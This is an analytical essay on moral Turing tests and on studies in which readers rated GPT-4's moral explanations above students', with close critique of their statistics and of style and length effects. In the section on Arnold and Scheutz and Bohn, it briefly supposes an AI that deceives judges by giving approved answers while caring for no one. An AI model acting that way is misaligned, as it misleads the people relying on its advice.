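# Moral Turing tests and why people rate AI moral explanations above human ones

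## The moral Turing test and its comparative form

A moral Turing test uses human judges to assess a machine's morality. The judges see moral answers or conduct from a machine and a human without being told which is which, and the machine passes if they cannot tell the two apart. In the comparative moral Turing test, the judges instead say which of the two is morally better or worse, and the machine passes if they do not rate it below the human. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed both versions in 2000, when no computer program could hold a conversation about ethics.

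The proposal remained theoretical for more than two decades, until the arrival of language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. A language model can write a paragraph on why it is wrong to open a friend's letters, and researchers can compare it with a person's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared the model GPT-4 with university students in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They knew of no earlier systematic test of either version. In their study and several since, readers have rated the machine's moral explanations as good as the human ones or better. A moral explanation gives the reasons for a verdict, which is the bare judgement that an act is or is not wrong. How much such a rating is worth depends partly on what Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted their tests to measure, and on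 how far the recent studies have moved away from that.

### Turing's imitation game

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too ill-defined to argue over, with a game. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a computer pretending to be human (Proudfoot 2024, *The Turing Test*), and has to work out which is which. The interrogator may ask about anything, from arithmetic to poetry, and nobody has to define thinking. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the parties correctly after five minutes. Tests can show whether a machine does that well, but whether such a machine would thereby show some level of thought is a conceptual question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's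 *The Turing Test* points out, and more transcripts will not settle it. At the end of the twentieth century, machines still seemed far from meeting Turing's prediction. The programs that competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on his game, gave themselves away under fairly crude questioning.

### Allen, Varner and Zinser's two tests

In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Allen, Varner and Zinser considered how to tell whether an attempt to build an artificial moral agent had succeeded. Ethical theory was of limited help because ethical theories disagree. A utilitarian judges an act by its effect on everyone's welfare, whereas a Kantian judges it by the principle on which the agent acts, so a robot that lies to a dying man to spare him distress may do well by one standard and badly by the other. They therefore adapted the imitation game, Turing's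 answer to a similar problem, by restricting the conversation to morality. If interrogators cannot identify the machine more often than chance would allow, it counts as a moral agent on this criterion, without anyone having to decide which theory is right.

Such a test rewards the ability to talk. A utilitarian would object to this, though a Kantian might not, since for Kant the reasoning behind an act bears on its moral worth. It also conflicts with the common view that small children (and perhaps dogs) have some moral agency although they cannot give reasons for what they do. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore considered a version in which the interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of actual, morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by the machine. Every reference that might identify the agents is removed, and the interrogator still has to pick out the machine.

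A machine can fail the moral Turing test by behaving better than people do. If it returns every lost wallet and keeps every confidence, while people in the same situations do so most of the time, an attentive interrogator will soon identify it. To pass, it would have to lapse about as often as people do. Allen, Varner and Zinser concluded that distinguishability was the wrong criterion. They proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which the interrogator says whether one of the two agents is less moral than the other.

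The tester scores it by counting. For each pair the judge may name one agent as the less moral, and the machine passes unless judges name it significantly more often than they name the human. A draw is a pass, then, and so is a win. How much "significantly" demands depends on the number of comparisons. Take the conventional one-sided threshold of 5 per cent, and assume that the comparisons are independent and that the judge always names somebody. In 20 comparisons, judges can name the machine as the worse agent 14 times and it still passes; in 1,000 comparisons, 527 times is enough to fail it. A bare pass only means that the judges did not show the machine to be worse, and a small test will not show very much. (A result in which judges positively prefer the machine is free of this weakness.)

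A machine can pass either test while failing the other. The machine that returns every wallet fails the test of indistinguishability but passes the comparative one. If judges consistently found a machine's conduct worse but attributed it to the human, because they expected a computer to be more scrupulous, the machine would avoid being identified but fail the comparison.

Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves raised two objections to the comparative test. First, its score is an aggregate, so a machine could pass even if judges found some of its actions plainly worse than the human's, as long as its other actions made up for them. A stricter rule could require that the machine never be judged worse in any single comparison. Second, even under that rule, the standard would be ordinary human conduct, which is arguably too low. People fall short and, up to a point, forgive one another, but it is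 far from clear that engineers should build the same lapses into a machine, or that anyone would tolerate calculated harm from one.

Another problem is that the comparative test can still fail a machine for being morally better than the human, which it was meant to prevent. The test avoids disputes between ethical theories by letting the judges set the standard. Suppose the judges are respectable citizens of a slaveholding town, and the machine hides a runaway whom the human would return to his owner. The judges would name the machine as the less moral agent. The comparative question therefore fixes the problem only when the judges can recognize that the machine is better.

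### Written explanations in place of actions

In the comparative test as originally described, judges were to compare descriptions of what two agents had done. In the studies since 2024, readers instead compare written explanations of why a third person's act is or is not wrong. They still judge which is morally better, as in the comparative test, but the material is moral talk, as in the earlier conversational test.

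Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that their test departs from Turing's format, and call it "modified". Participants could not question either source, and nobody instructed the model to pass for a human. The researchers wanted to reproduce the brief, one-shot way most people consult such a system, much as they would a search engine, and to find out what people attribute to it under those conditions. The design is sensible for that purpose, but the change of material matters when someone reads the result as a measure of the machine's morality.

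Rating written moral explanations brings back the emphasis on articulacy that Allen, Varner and Zinser tried to leave behind. In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) object that versions of the test concentrate on conversation and neglect morally significant actions. This criticism seems wrong about the comparative test, since Allen, Varner and Zinser included actions in it to address the same worry. It fits the later studies rather well, though, because someone can write a fine paragraph about returning lost wallets without returning one or giving anything up.

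The wording of the material also matters. When judges compare actions, a third party can describe both in the same neutral style and remove details that might reveal the agent. Rewriting an explanation this way would change what the judges are rating, because readers take in its vocabulary, order, length and warmth along with its reasons. In easy cases, both explanations are also likely to reach the same verdict, whereas two agents who find a wallet may do different things with it. Two writers discussing an armed robbery will both condemn it, so readers can choose between them only by their reasons and their prose.

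The comparative form also lacks an interrogator, because the reader judges two finished paragraphs and cannot ask questions. In Turing's game, the judge relied entirely on questioning. A judge who can ask questions can change a detail of the case and see whether the answer changes as it should, or offer an example in which the stated principle has an unwelcome consequence.

The switch from conduct to explanations also has an advantage, because conduct doesn't always show how an agent arrived at it. A driver who brakes for some other reason may spare a child he never saw. If an explanation mentions the child when nobody had pointed her out, that is at least some evidence that its source can pick out the morally relevant facts. This ability, called moral sensitivity, is one part of moral competence. Moral competence also includes weighing those facts, judging well and acting accordingly, and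 no explanation can demonstrate the last of these.

### Arnold and Scheutz's objection and Bohn's defence

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who work on human-robot interaction at Tufts University, think that returning to actions would not be enough. In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), they argue that the flaw is imitation itself, and that it also affects tests that use scenarios of morally accountable action. A system that imitates well may be deceiving its judges, or it may reach acceptable behaviour by inadequate reasoning. For example, a care robot might bring medicine punctually only because its software is designed to minimise complaints, and it would then fail a patient who cannot speak. A system may also perform worse than it could, since imitation requires only human-like performance.

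Arnold and Scheutz recommend verification instead of the test. They want designers to build a system whose decision-making is transparent and explicitly represents the norms it rests on, and whose reasoning reliably indicates what the system will do. An engineer could then find the fault in the care robot before it is used with a patient. Their complaint about underperformance is their strongest against the test of indistinguishability. The comparative test at least allows a machine that does better than humans to pass, though it too requires only parity. A machine can pass either version despite deception or bad reasoning, as long as the outward result looks right.

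Einar Duenger Bohn, a philosopher at the University of Agder in Norway, takes the other side. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asks whether an artificial intelligence can act morally and defends the test as a good *sufficiency* test for whether it does. (Diane Proudfoot responded in the same journal, and Bohn (2025) replied to her in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*.) If passing is sufficient, then whatever passes acts morally, but nothing follows about what fails. The claim therefore avoids objections based on things that might act morally and still fail, such as a machine that is recognisably too good, a machine that offends its judges with an unpopular truth, or a dog.

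The objection from deception still applies. A single counterexample would refute the claim that passing the test is sufficient for acting morally, and a successful deceiver seems to be one. A system with no regard for anybody could pass by predicting which answers people approve of and giving those answers for as long as approval is useful to it.

The answer depends on what "acting morally" means. In a thin sense, it means doing what morality requires, whatever the motive. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives the right change because a reputation for honesty is good for trade, acts morally in this sense, and so does the deceiver while it keeps up its performance. In a thicker sense, the agent must do the right thing for the right reasons, and the deceiver then shows that the sufficiency claim is false. Everyday speech already allows thin senses of some words for machines. Beavers, in *Moral Machines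 and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, remarks that he can call his phone smart without taking it to be thoughtful, insightful or wise. If people came to use "moral" in a similarly thin sense, Bohn's claim would be easier to defend, but it would offer less reassurance to anyone wondering whether to rely on the machine.

A defender of the test can fairly reply that nobody inspects other people's motives either, and Turing made a similar argument about thinking. People judge their neighbours to be decent from what those neighbours say and do, and it seems unfair to hold a machine to a stricter standard. But a neighbour's record is usually long, and it includes times when being decent went against her own interests and times when she didn't know anyone was watching. The reply therefore supports a test that draws on a similar record, but gives very little support to one that consists of reading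 a paragraph once.

Verification has its own problem, because an engineer must know which norms are right before checking that a system follows them. Allen, Varner and Zinser were trying to get around disagreement on that question. A fully transparent machine can still reliably apply a bad rule. Moreover, Arnold and Scheutz were mainly concerned with autonomous social robots, whose designers could in principle write the norms into the software. A language model contains no such list of norms. Its answers come from a very large number of numerical weights adjusted during training, so an engineer cannot simply look up the rule that produced a given verdict.

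By Arnold and Scheutz's criterion, the model's own moral explanation can replace the missing list only if it reliably predicts what the model does when it has to act. Readers comparing two paragraphs can't check this, even though an explanation looks much like the reasoning itself. Judging by the studies since 2024, then, Arnold and Scheutz have the stronger case. Bohn's claim is most plausible when the test of conduct is long and varied and the notion of acting morally is thin, and a blind rating of explanations, in which readers don't know the source, is not such a test.

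### Three reasons for preferring a text

Even so, readers in these studies prefer some texts to others, and they must have reasons. Suppose a landlord finds a diary that a former tenant left behind, reads it, and posts it back to her. Two people each explain in a few sentences whether he did wrong. Why might a reader who knows nothing about either of them prefer the first explanation?

People may prefer one explanation because it is better reasoned. It might include the point that posting the diary back does not undo the reading, or that the landlord could have found the owner's name on the cover, while the other contains only the claim that privacy is important. Of the three possible reasons for the preference, only this one would make a high rating direct evidence of moral competence.

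Readers may rate one moral explanation above another because it is better written. Both texts could contain the same considerations and give them the same weight, but if one is orderly, calm and fluent while the other wanders and has spelling mistakes, readers may credit the author of the tidier text with more intelligence or virtue. Better prose can therefore raise perceived moral expertise, which is how morally competent readers take an author to be, without any improvement in the thinking.

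A reader may also prefer a text because they agree with it. Someone who already believes that the landlord did wrong will tend to find more sense in a text that condemns him. To compare the quality of the texts, Aharoni and colleagues asked readers questions that included "Which response do you agree with more?" and one about which author was more virtuous. It is legitimate to ask about agreement, but agreement alone does not measure how well a text is reasoned, as the slaveholding judges showed.

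These reasons can all apply at once, and they can overlap. Clear prose sometimes comes from clear thought, so a reader who knows nothing else about an author has some reason to treat it as a sign of good thinking. Favoring a text that shares one's belief isn't always prejudice either, because if the belief is true, the text is right on that point. But a preference alone doesn't show which reason produced it.

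Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the texts or the readers. If a preference rests on better reasoning, it should persist when someone rewrites both explanations in the same plain style, and readers who reject the verdict should share it to some extent. If it rests on the writing, the rewrite should weaken or eliminate it. If it rests on agreement, it should reverse among readers with the opposite opinion, but researchers can't test this with cases such as armed robbery, where nearly everyone holds the same opinion. Even a preference that passed all these tests would show better moral reasoning only if readers can recognise such reasoning, and accounts of moral expertise disagree about whether they can.

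## GPT-4 against university students

Aharoni and colleagues published their comparison of GPT-4 with university students in *Scientific Reports* in April 2024. In a prediction registered in advance, they correctly expected American adults who did not know the source to rate GPT-4's moral explanations above the students'. They also predicted that the same adults, once told that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, would do no better than chance at picking it out, but the adults did better than chance.

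### Ten transgressions and twenty explanations

The explanations covered five moral transgressions and five conventional ones. A moral transgression typically harms somebody, and people consider it wrong even if an authority permits it. The moral cases included a robbery at gunpoint, an assault on a pizza delivery boy and the shooting of a dog. A conventional transgression only breaks a social norm, as when a man wears a ripped T-shirt and shorts to his mother's funeral, or a skirt to the office. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) reports that three-year-olds can already draw this distinction in some cases. They accept that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but deny that a teacher's permission would make it fine to hit someone.

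The human explanations came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who wrote a few sentences on why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters checked that each answer was at least 150 characters long, addressed the question and gave at least one moral reason. They also scored its quality and how far they agreed with it. The researchers kept the top-ranked answers, using a third rater to break ties.

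GPT-4 received the same question. Without further instructions, it wrote much more than the students, so the researchers told it to answer as directly as possible and in under 600 characters. They kept its first answer to each case. These answers averaged 405 characters, a quarter longer than the students' average of 324. They also varied less in length, ranging from 331 to 467 characters compared with 192 to 560 for the students, so even GPT-4's shortest answer was longer than the students' average.

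The researchers corrected the grammar in both the students' and GPT-4's answers where they thought it necessary. They also cut phrases such as "In my opinion", because nearly all of GPT-4's answers began that way. This removed some superficial reasons for preferring one text to another, but kept the vocabulary, the order of the points and most of the difference in length.

### The blind rating

Aharoni and colleagues report a sample of 299 adults in their abstract, but their results are based on 286. Both figures appear in the preprint and the published article. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 64 did not complete the survey, which left 299. Another 13 failed a check on attention or comprehension, which left 286. The researchers recruited the sample to match the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Most participants had seldom talked to a language model in the previous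 month.

Each participant read all ten pairs, with the two explanations side by side and unlabelled, and answered ten questions about each pair by choosing one text or "no preference". The researchers had not yet mentioned a computer when they asked who had written the passages, and only seven people named a machine. Aharoni and colleagues write that the "vast majority" thought undergraduates had written them, but the number was 153, or 53 per cent.

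For each question, a choice of GPT-4 counted as −1, a choice of the student as +1 and "no preference" as 0. Adding up the ten pairs gives every reader a score between −10, if GPT-4 won every time, and +10, if the students did. Readers favoured GPT-4 reliably on seven of the ten qualities:

| Quality | Median score | Mean score | Pairs won by GPT-4, out of 10, if nobody chose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
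| More intelligent | −3 | −2.96 | 6.5 |
| More rational | −2 | −2.40 | 6.2 |
| Agree with more | −2 | −2.10 | 6.1 |
| More trustworthy | −1 | −1.54 | 5.8 |
| More virtuous | −1 | −1.17 | 5.6 |
| Fairer | −1 | −1.12 | 5.6 |
| Better person | −1 | −1.08 | 5.5 |

The last column is calculated from the means. A reader's score is *h* − *g*, where *g* is the number of pairs in which the reader favoured GPT-4 and *h* is the number in which the reader favoured the student. If readers always picked a side, *h* + *g* = 10, so a mean score of −2.10 on agreement gives *g* = (10 + 2.10) / 2 = 6.05. On average, readers would then have agreed more with GPT-4 in about six pairs and with the student in about four. For the same score, any use of "no preference" lowers both numbers. If readers chose it for four pairs, the score would mean about four pairs for GPT-4 and two for the students. Readers therefore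 favoured GPT-4 in at most about six pairs on average, although its share of the pairs in which they took a side may have been higher than 60 per cent.

The median score was zero for compassion, emotion and bias. The researchers ran ten tests, so they divided the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by ten, to 0.5 per cent. The slight tendency to find GPT-4 less biased (p = 0.046) was therefore not significant, though it would have been at the usual threshold.

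These results are more than enough for GPT-4 to pass the comparative moral Turing test as Aharoni and colleagues ran it. But its lead was smallest on the qualities closest to what Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted judges to assess. Its lead on virtue, fairness and being a better person was less than half its lead on intelligence, so readers seem to have thought the writer of its answers was more intelligent than the student but only slightly better as a person.

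### What the effect size measures

Aharoni and colleagues also averaged each reader's ten scores into one measure of overall quality, reversing the scores for bias and emotion so that more of either lowered a text's score. It is debatable whether emotion is a fault in an explanation of why an act is wrong. The median on this measure was −1.40, which is a split of 5.7 pairs to 4.3 if nobody abstained. The researchers report an effect size of *r* = −0.64, which they call large, although the split seems small.

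The value of *r* comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which leaves out readers with a score of exactly zero and ranks the rest by how far their scores are from zero, in either direction. The test then adds up the ranks of the readers who leaned towards the students. This sum would be about half of the total of all the ranks if readers leaned neither way overall, but here it was about an eighth. Expressed as a standardised figure, that shortfall is *z* = −10.88. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by the square root of the number of readers gives *r* = 10.88 / √286 = 0.64.

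If every reader's score were ten times smaller, the median would shrink from −1.40 to −0.14, almost an even split (5.07 pairs to 4.93). But no reader would change sides and their order would stay the same, so the ranks, *z* and *r* would not change. An *r* of 0.64 would then describe readers who had almost no preference between the two sources. If every reader favoured GPT-4 by the same tiny margin, *r* would be even higher.

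The statistic *r* measures how consistently readers leaned in one direction, while the median is a better guide to how far they leaned. Most readers in this study leaned towards GPT-4, typically by a modest amount. News reports that people found its moral reasoning superior are accurate about the direction, but they can easily give the impression that GPT-4 won nearly every comparison. On the typical quality, it cannot have won many more than half.

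### The robbery at gunpoint

Aharoni and colleagues print one pair of explanations in full. The case involves a man who follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint to get money for drugs. Both explanations open by calling the act wrong, so a reader who cares only about the verdict has no reason to prefer either one. Both also mention the victim and the drugs.

The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent person, who was deeply affected whether or not he pulled the trigger. The student added that the robber's intentions were bad from the start, because he took a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 called the threat a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", and said that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's answer was 58 words long, and the student's was 46.

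GPT-4's reasoning has the advantage of naming what the robber violated. This shows why a threat is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, and a reader could apply the same point to blackmail or stalking. The student assumed that the victim worked hard and handed over his money, but the case shows neither, and robbing an idle man would be just as wrong. GPT-4 also made an unsupported assumption, that the man was an addict.

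But the student's explanation also has merit. Having a gun pointed at you is terrible in itself, and the student comes close to saying so in the remark about the trigger. GPT-4's sentence about rights makes the same point more abstractly and conveys less of what happened to the man in the alley. GPT-4 also spends almost half its explanation on the social harm of drugs, which matters much less than the gun. A philosophy tutor might reasonably give GPT-4 a slightly higher mark, partly for its phrasing.

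This pair also shows why the question about agreement is hard to interpret, since both texts reach the same verdict. GPT-4 won six pairs in ten on agreement, and those wins cannot all have come from readers choosing the text that shared their verdict.

### Moral and conventional cases

Readers preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the moral cases than on the conventional ones. Each set had five pairs, so scores could run from −5 to +5, with negative scores favoring GPT-4. The medians were −0.90 for the moral cases and −0.40 for the conventional ones. (The published article omits the decimal points in the preprint and prints −90 and −40 by mistake.) If there were no abstentions, GPT-4 won about 3 of the 5 moral pairs and 2.7 of the 5 conventional pairs.

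Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its moral verdicts more impartially and with more nuance than the students did. Reynolds (2024), in *AI's moral musings seem more convincing than humans'*, an article for the British Psychological Society, suggests almost the opposite. She proposes that serious wrongs may suit black-and-white explanations, which an AI system may be good at producing, while conventional cases require knowledge of subtle social rules. The gunpoint pair fits her suggestion a little better, as neither text has much nuance. A third possibility is that opinions on the conventional cases are more divided. Some people see nothing wrong with a man wearing a skirt to work, and their agreement or disagreement with a verdict could outweigh any difference in how well the two sources argued. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

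### Picking out the machine

After the blind rating, the researchers told participants that a computer chatbot had written one text in each pair. Participants then saw the same ten pairs again and said which text was the computer's. They were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied by case. It was highest for a case about trying on a shirt in a shop (82 per cent), followed by the T-shirt at the funeral (81 per cent) and the robbery (79 per cent). It was lowest for the dog (59 per cent) and for a case about setting a fire (58 per cent), the only one of the ten to miss the stricter threshold for significance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the test of indistinguishability, a combination that Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen.

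*AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, wrongly puts the success rate at about 80 per cent of cases. The figure is the share of participants, 80.1 per cent, who were right on more than half of their ten pairs, which includes anyone who got only six right.

Aharoni told Dolan that people recognised the machine because it was "too good", though in the article he and his colleagues offer this more tentatively, as one explanation among others. If they are right, people should identify GPT-4 more often where they prefer it more. However, readers preferred it more on the moral cases than on the conventional ones, yet identified it slightly less often, at about 70 per cent against 73 per cent. This comparison does not support the explanation, though ten cases are too few to settle the matter.

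When the researchers asked how the human and computer responses differed, 70 per cent of participants ticked word choice and 70 per cent ticked length, but only 48 per cent ticked rationality. Participants had read all twenty texts by then, including ten that GPT-4 had written in a consistent style, and Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have noticed the similarity in retrospect.

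People gave these explanations after learning that a computer was involved, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. In the blind rating, for example, readers found neither source reliably more emotional. Once they knew about the computer, 58 per cent ticked emotionality as a difference, and in their written comments 68 per cent mentioned at least once how rational or emotional the texts were, mostly describing the computer's as more rational. They may have looked harder the second time, but it seems at least as likely that they were describing what they expect of computers.

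### Easy cases, student authors and no dialogue

Each scenario states the important fact outright, so neither GPT-4 nor the students had much opportunity to show moral sensitivity. None of the moral cases requires weighing one serious consideration against another, as a real dilemma would. The scenarios came from earlier research on psychopathy. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, asked 109 prisoners to tell moral transgressions from conventional ones, and found that a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict success. The 2024 article sensibly concludes that if psychopaths can make this distinction, GPT-4's ability to make it is poor evidence of moral intelligence.

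Aharoni and colleagues take the comparison with psychopaths further, noting that GPT-4 scored highly on intelligence and rationality but not on compassion or emotion, much like people who "know the words but not the music". The likeness does not follow from their data. The scores are relative to the students, and the two tied on compassion, so the result is no more a sign of psychopathy in GPT-4 than in the students. Relative scores also cannot show that readers thought either source was good, only that they thought one was better than the other.

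The researchers deliberately gave the humans an advantage by comparing the best student answers with GPT-4's first ones, which makes the result more impressive than a comparison with average answers would have been. But the students were beginners in philosophy, and even the best of 68 beginners may not explain a moral verdict especially well. The article recommends repeating the test with graduate students or lecturers in philosophy, and Aharoni told Dolan that he would like to use professors and subtler scenarios next.

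A less obvious limitation is the small number of texts. With 286 readers, one can be fairly sure how Americans would rate these ten pairs, but adding more readers would not show how they would rate other pairs. GPT-4's answers vary from one attempt to the next and depend heavily on the wording of the question, and the researchers used only one answer per case from one model. They acknowledge that this limits how far the result generalises, and recommend sampling several answers from several models. They also warn that both sources were Western, so readers elsewhere might judge such explanations differently.

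Aharoni and colleagues say that people did well to identify the machine without any dialogue, since questioning would probably have given them more evidence. Questioning might also have changed the quality ratings, for instance if a reader had asked the student whether it mattered that the victim was hard-working. The researchers also think that people might have identified GPT-4 less often if it had been told to pass for a person.

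Aharoni and colleagues chose not to match the two sources in length, because people who consult a model seldom hold it to a word count. This makes the comparison more realistic, but the ratings cannot show how much readers were responding to length and wording. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, takes up this point. Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a text means, but they call for a repeat with texts matched more closely.

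The researchers interpret the result more cautiously than many of the headlines did. They doubt that current language models have moral intelligence, and suggest that these models may talk persuasively about morality without regard for truth. They worry that people will take bad advice because it sounds virtuous and trustworthy. At the end of the study, participants were somewhat reluctant to consider asking an AI system for moral advice, averaging 2.38 on a willingness scale from 1 to 5, and they thought it fairly unlikely that a computer would ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. But this reluctance only protects people who know they are reading a machine's advice, and all but seven of the 286 participants had failed to suspect a computer before the researchers mentioned one.

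## How much of the preference comes from style

In the title of their 2025 reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, Warren, Nichols and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lead over the students to style. Style here means anything a writer could change in a text without changing its reasons, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and tone. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), Liew, Tan and colleagues interpret the reply as suggesting that specialised language and advanced "psycholinguistic features" (properties of wording that affect how people process a text) can make readers more likely to see an artificial agent as morally superior. Aharoni and his colleague Nahmias published an answer to the reply in the same journal.

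The ten pairs of texts that Aharoni and colleagues used are not enough on their own to establish whether style causes the preference, however carefully someone measures their language. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote one text and a student wrote the other, so the style and the reasons always changed together.

### Four versions of one explanation

Researchers could separate the two by writing four explanations of the same case. For the landlord who read his former tenant's diary before posting it back, they might look like this:

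| | Polished style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger reasons** | Returning the diary did not undo the intrusion. The owner's name was on the cover, so he had no need to open it. | He sent it back but he'd already read it, so that doesn't fix anything. And her name was on the front. He didn't have to open it. |
| **Weaker reasons** | Privacy is a fundamental value, and respect for personal boundaries is the foundation of trust between individuals. | It's private. You just don't read other people's private stuff. People need to be able to trust each other. |

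All four texts condemn the landlord. The two texts in a row give the same reasons in different styles, so comparing them shows the effect of style. Comparing the two in a column, which share a style, shows the effect of the reasons.

The comparison between GPT-4 and the students doesn't separate the effect of style from the effect of reasons. Suppose GPT-4's style earns it *s* points more than the student's on some rating scale, and its reasons earn it *r* points more. The blind rating measures only the total, *s* + *r*. If GPT-4 leads by 1 point, style and reasons could have contributed half a point each. It could also be that *s* = 1.5 and *r* = −0.5, in which case readers preferred GPT-4 even though they thought the student's reasons were better.

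Swapping the styles would show how much of GPT-4's lead comes from its reasons (*r*) and how much from its style (*s*). If someone rewrote the student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's, GPT-4's reasons would lead by *r* − *s*. If that lead were 0.2 points and the original lead, *r* + *s*, were 1 point, then *r* would be 0.6 points and *s* would be 0.4.

This arithmetic assumes that polish adds the same amount to a rating whatever the reasons are, which may not be true. Readers might rate stronger reasons 2 points above weaker ones when the prose is plain, but only half a point above when it is polished. That would be more worrying than a fixed bonus. A fixed bonus would cancel out when someone compared two answers from language models, since both would be polished, but the reader would still be worse at telling good reasons from bad.

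A rewriter can easily add or drop a reason. To check for this, assistants who did not know the purpose of the study could list the reasons in each version, and the researchers could discard any rewrite whose list had changed. The researchers would also need many cases, because testing four texts about a diary would reveal little about how people rate other texts.

A limited search found no experiment in which readers rated the same moral reasons written in two styles. Aharoni and colleagues compared GPT-4's reasons in GPT-4's style with students' reasons in the students' style. They did not test GPT-4's reasons in the students' style or the students' reasons in GPT-4's style. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) compares advice that includes an argument with advice that has none, so it doesn't show how much the wording of an argument matters. Style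 probably contributed to GPT-4's lead, but we can't tell whether its contribution was small or large until someone tests the two missing combinations.

### A warm chatbot and a competent one

One experiment varied a chatbot's manner separately from its moral position. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao recruited 447 people in China to talk to a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was warm and supportive and used emojis with some participants, and was formal and efficient with others.

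Each participant then read a moral dilemma in which either lives were at stake or the harm was less serious, and the chatbot gave an answer that the researchers had written in advance. The answer either accepted harm to some people to prevent greater harm or refused to cause harm. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness and its capacity for deliberate moral choice and for moral emotions such as concern.

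The chatbot's manner alone had little effect on how much moral agency or emotion people saw in it. Zhang told Dolan this was a surprise. It counts against the simplest version of the argument from style, in which a kind or clever tone makes any advice seem more moral. But an average effect can be small because larger effects cancel out. For example, if warmth added half a point to the ratings in low-stakes cases and took away half a point in high-stakes ones, its average effect would be zero. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more caring and trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they saw more agency and emotion in the competent one, particularly if it recommended the trade-off.

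If the right tone depends on the case, that might help explain why readers preferred GPT-4 more strongly on moral transgressions than on conventional ones. Formal talk of rights and autonomy suits a robbery at gunpoint, but it can sound slightly absurd when applied to wearing a ripped T-shirt to a funeral. This is only a guess, because Aharoni and colleagues did not vary the tone.

Zhang and Zhao's experiment also differs from a blind rating of explanations. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. They had already seen its manner in the earlier conversation about stress, so they may have been judging the chatbot itself rather than the wording of its advice. And the two moral positions were different verdicts, whereas the rows of the table require better and worse arguments for the same verdict.

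### Length and confidence

The evidence about length is firmer, though it comes from factual questions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the part of the study on wording, 179 people judged 40 answers each.

The researchers had the models explain their answers in nine ways, combining three degrees of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. The briefest version contained only the answer and the statement of confidence, about nine words in total.

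People trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer. Their confidence rose from the briefest version to the short one, and again from the short one to the long one. For the second increase, the researchers report a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. Statements of confidence also had a strong effect, even though the models wrote "I am sure" only because they were instructed to.

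Longer explanations made people more confident in right and wrong answers alike, without helping them tell the two apart. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the probability that a participant would have more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the Bayes factor for that comparison (0.23) favours no real difference.

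In one of the article's examples, two carts collide and stick together, and the task is to say what they have in common immediately afterwards. The correct answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation has this answer, but it is based on the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions. In fact, momentum is conserved, and the carts share a velocity because they are stuck together. A reader who has forgotten school physics would probably not notice the error.

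Readers of moral explanations probably depend less on the text than Steyvers and colleagues' participants did. Most of those participants did not know enough to check the answers, and in the multiple-choice experiments 82 per cent of their own answers agreed with the model's. A reader of the robbery case already knows that the robber did wrong and has some idea why.

The long explanations in the experiment were also about three to four times as long as the short ones, whereas GPT-4's answers were on average only a quarter longer than the students'. Length could account for some of GPT-4's lead, but we can't assume an effect of the same size. Length also isn't purely a matter of style, since a longer text usually contains more. The experiment shows that people can give credit for extra content that is of no use to them, so a comparison of two styles would have to rule out the effect of such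 content too.

### Moral vocabulary and the impression of intelligence

Some earlier evidence suggests that language models use more moral vocabulary than people do. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) analysed data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Participants had said how far they agreed with a claim, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, before and after reading an argument of about 250 words.

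The arguments from Claude 3 Opus used more moral language than the human arguments, with average scores of 12.1 and 9.9 on a standard dictionary of moral terms. They were also harder to read, requiring about one more year of schooling according to a common readability formula. The two sets of arguments did not differ in how positive or negative their language was.

These averages probably come from fewer texts than the sample size. Carrasco-Farré analysed 672 responses to the model's arguments, which equals 56 claims times four prompts times three, and the word counts in the article are all multiples of three. Each argument appears to have entered the analysis three times, once for each person who read it. Correcting for this would make the margins of error about 1.7 times as wide, but the differences in moral vocabulary and difficulty would remain.

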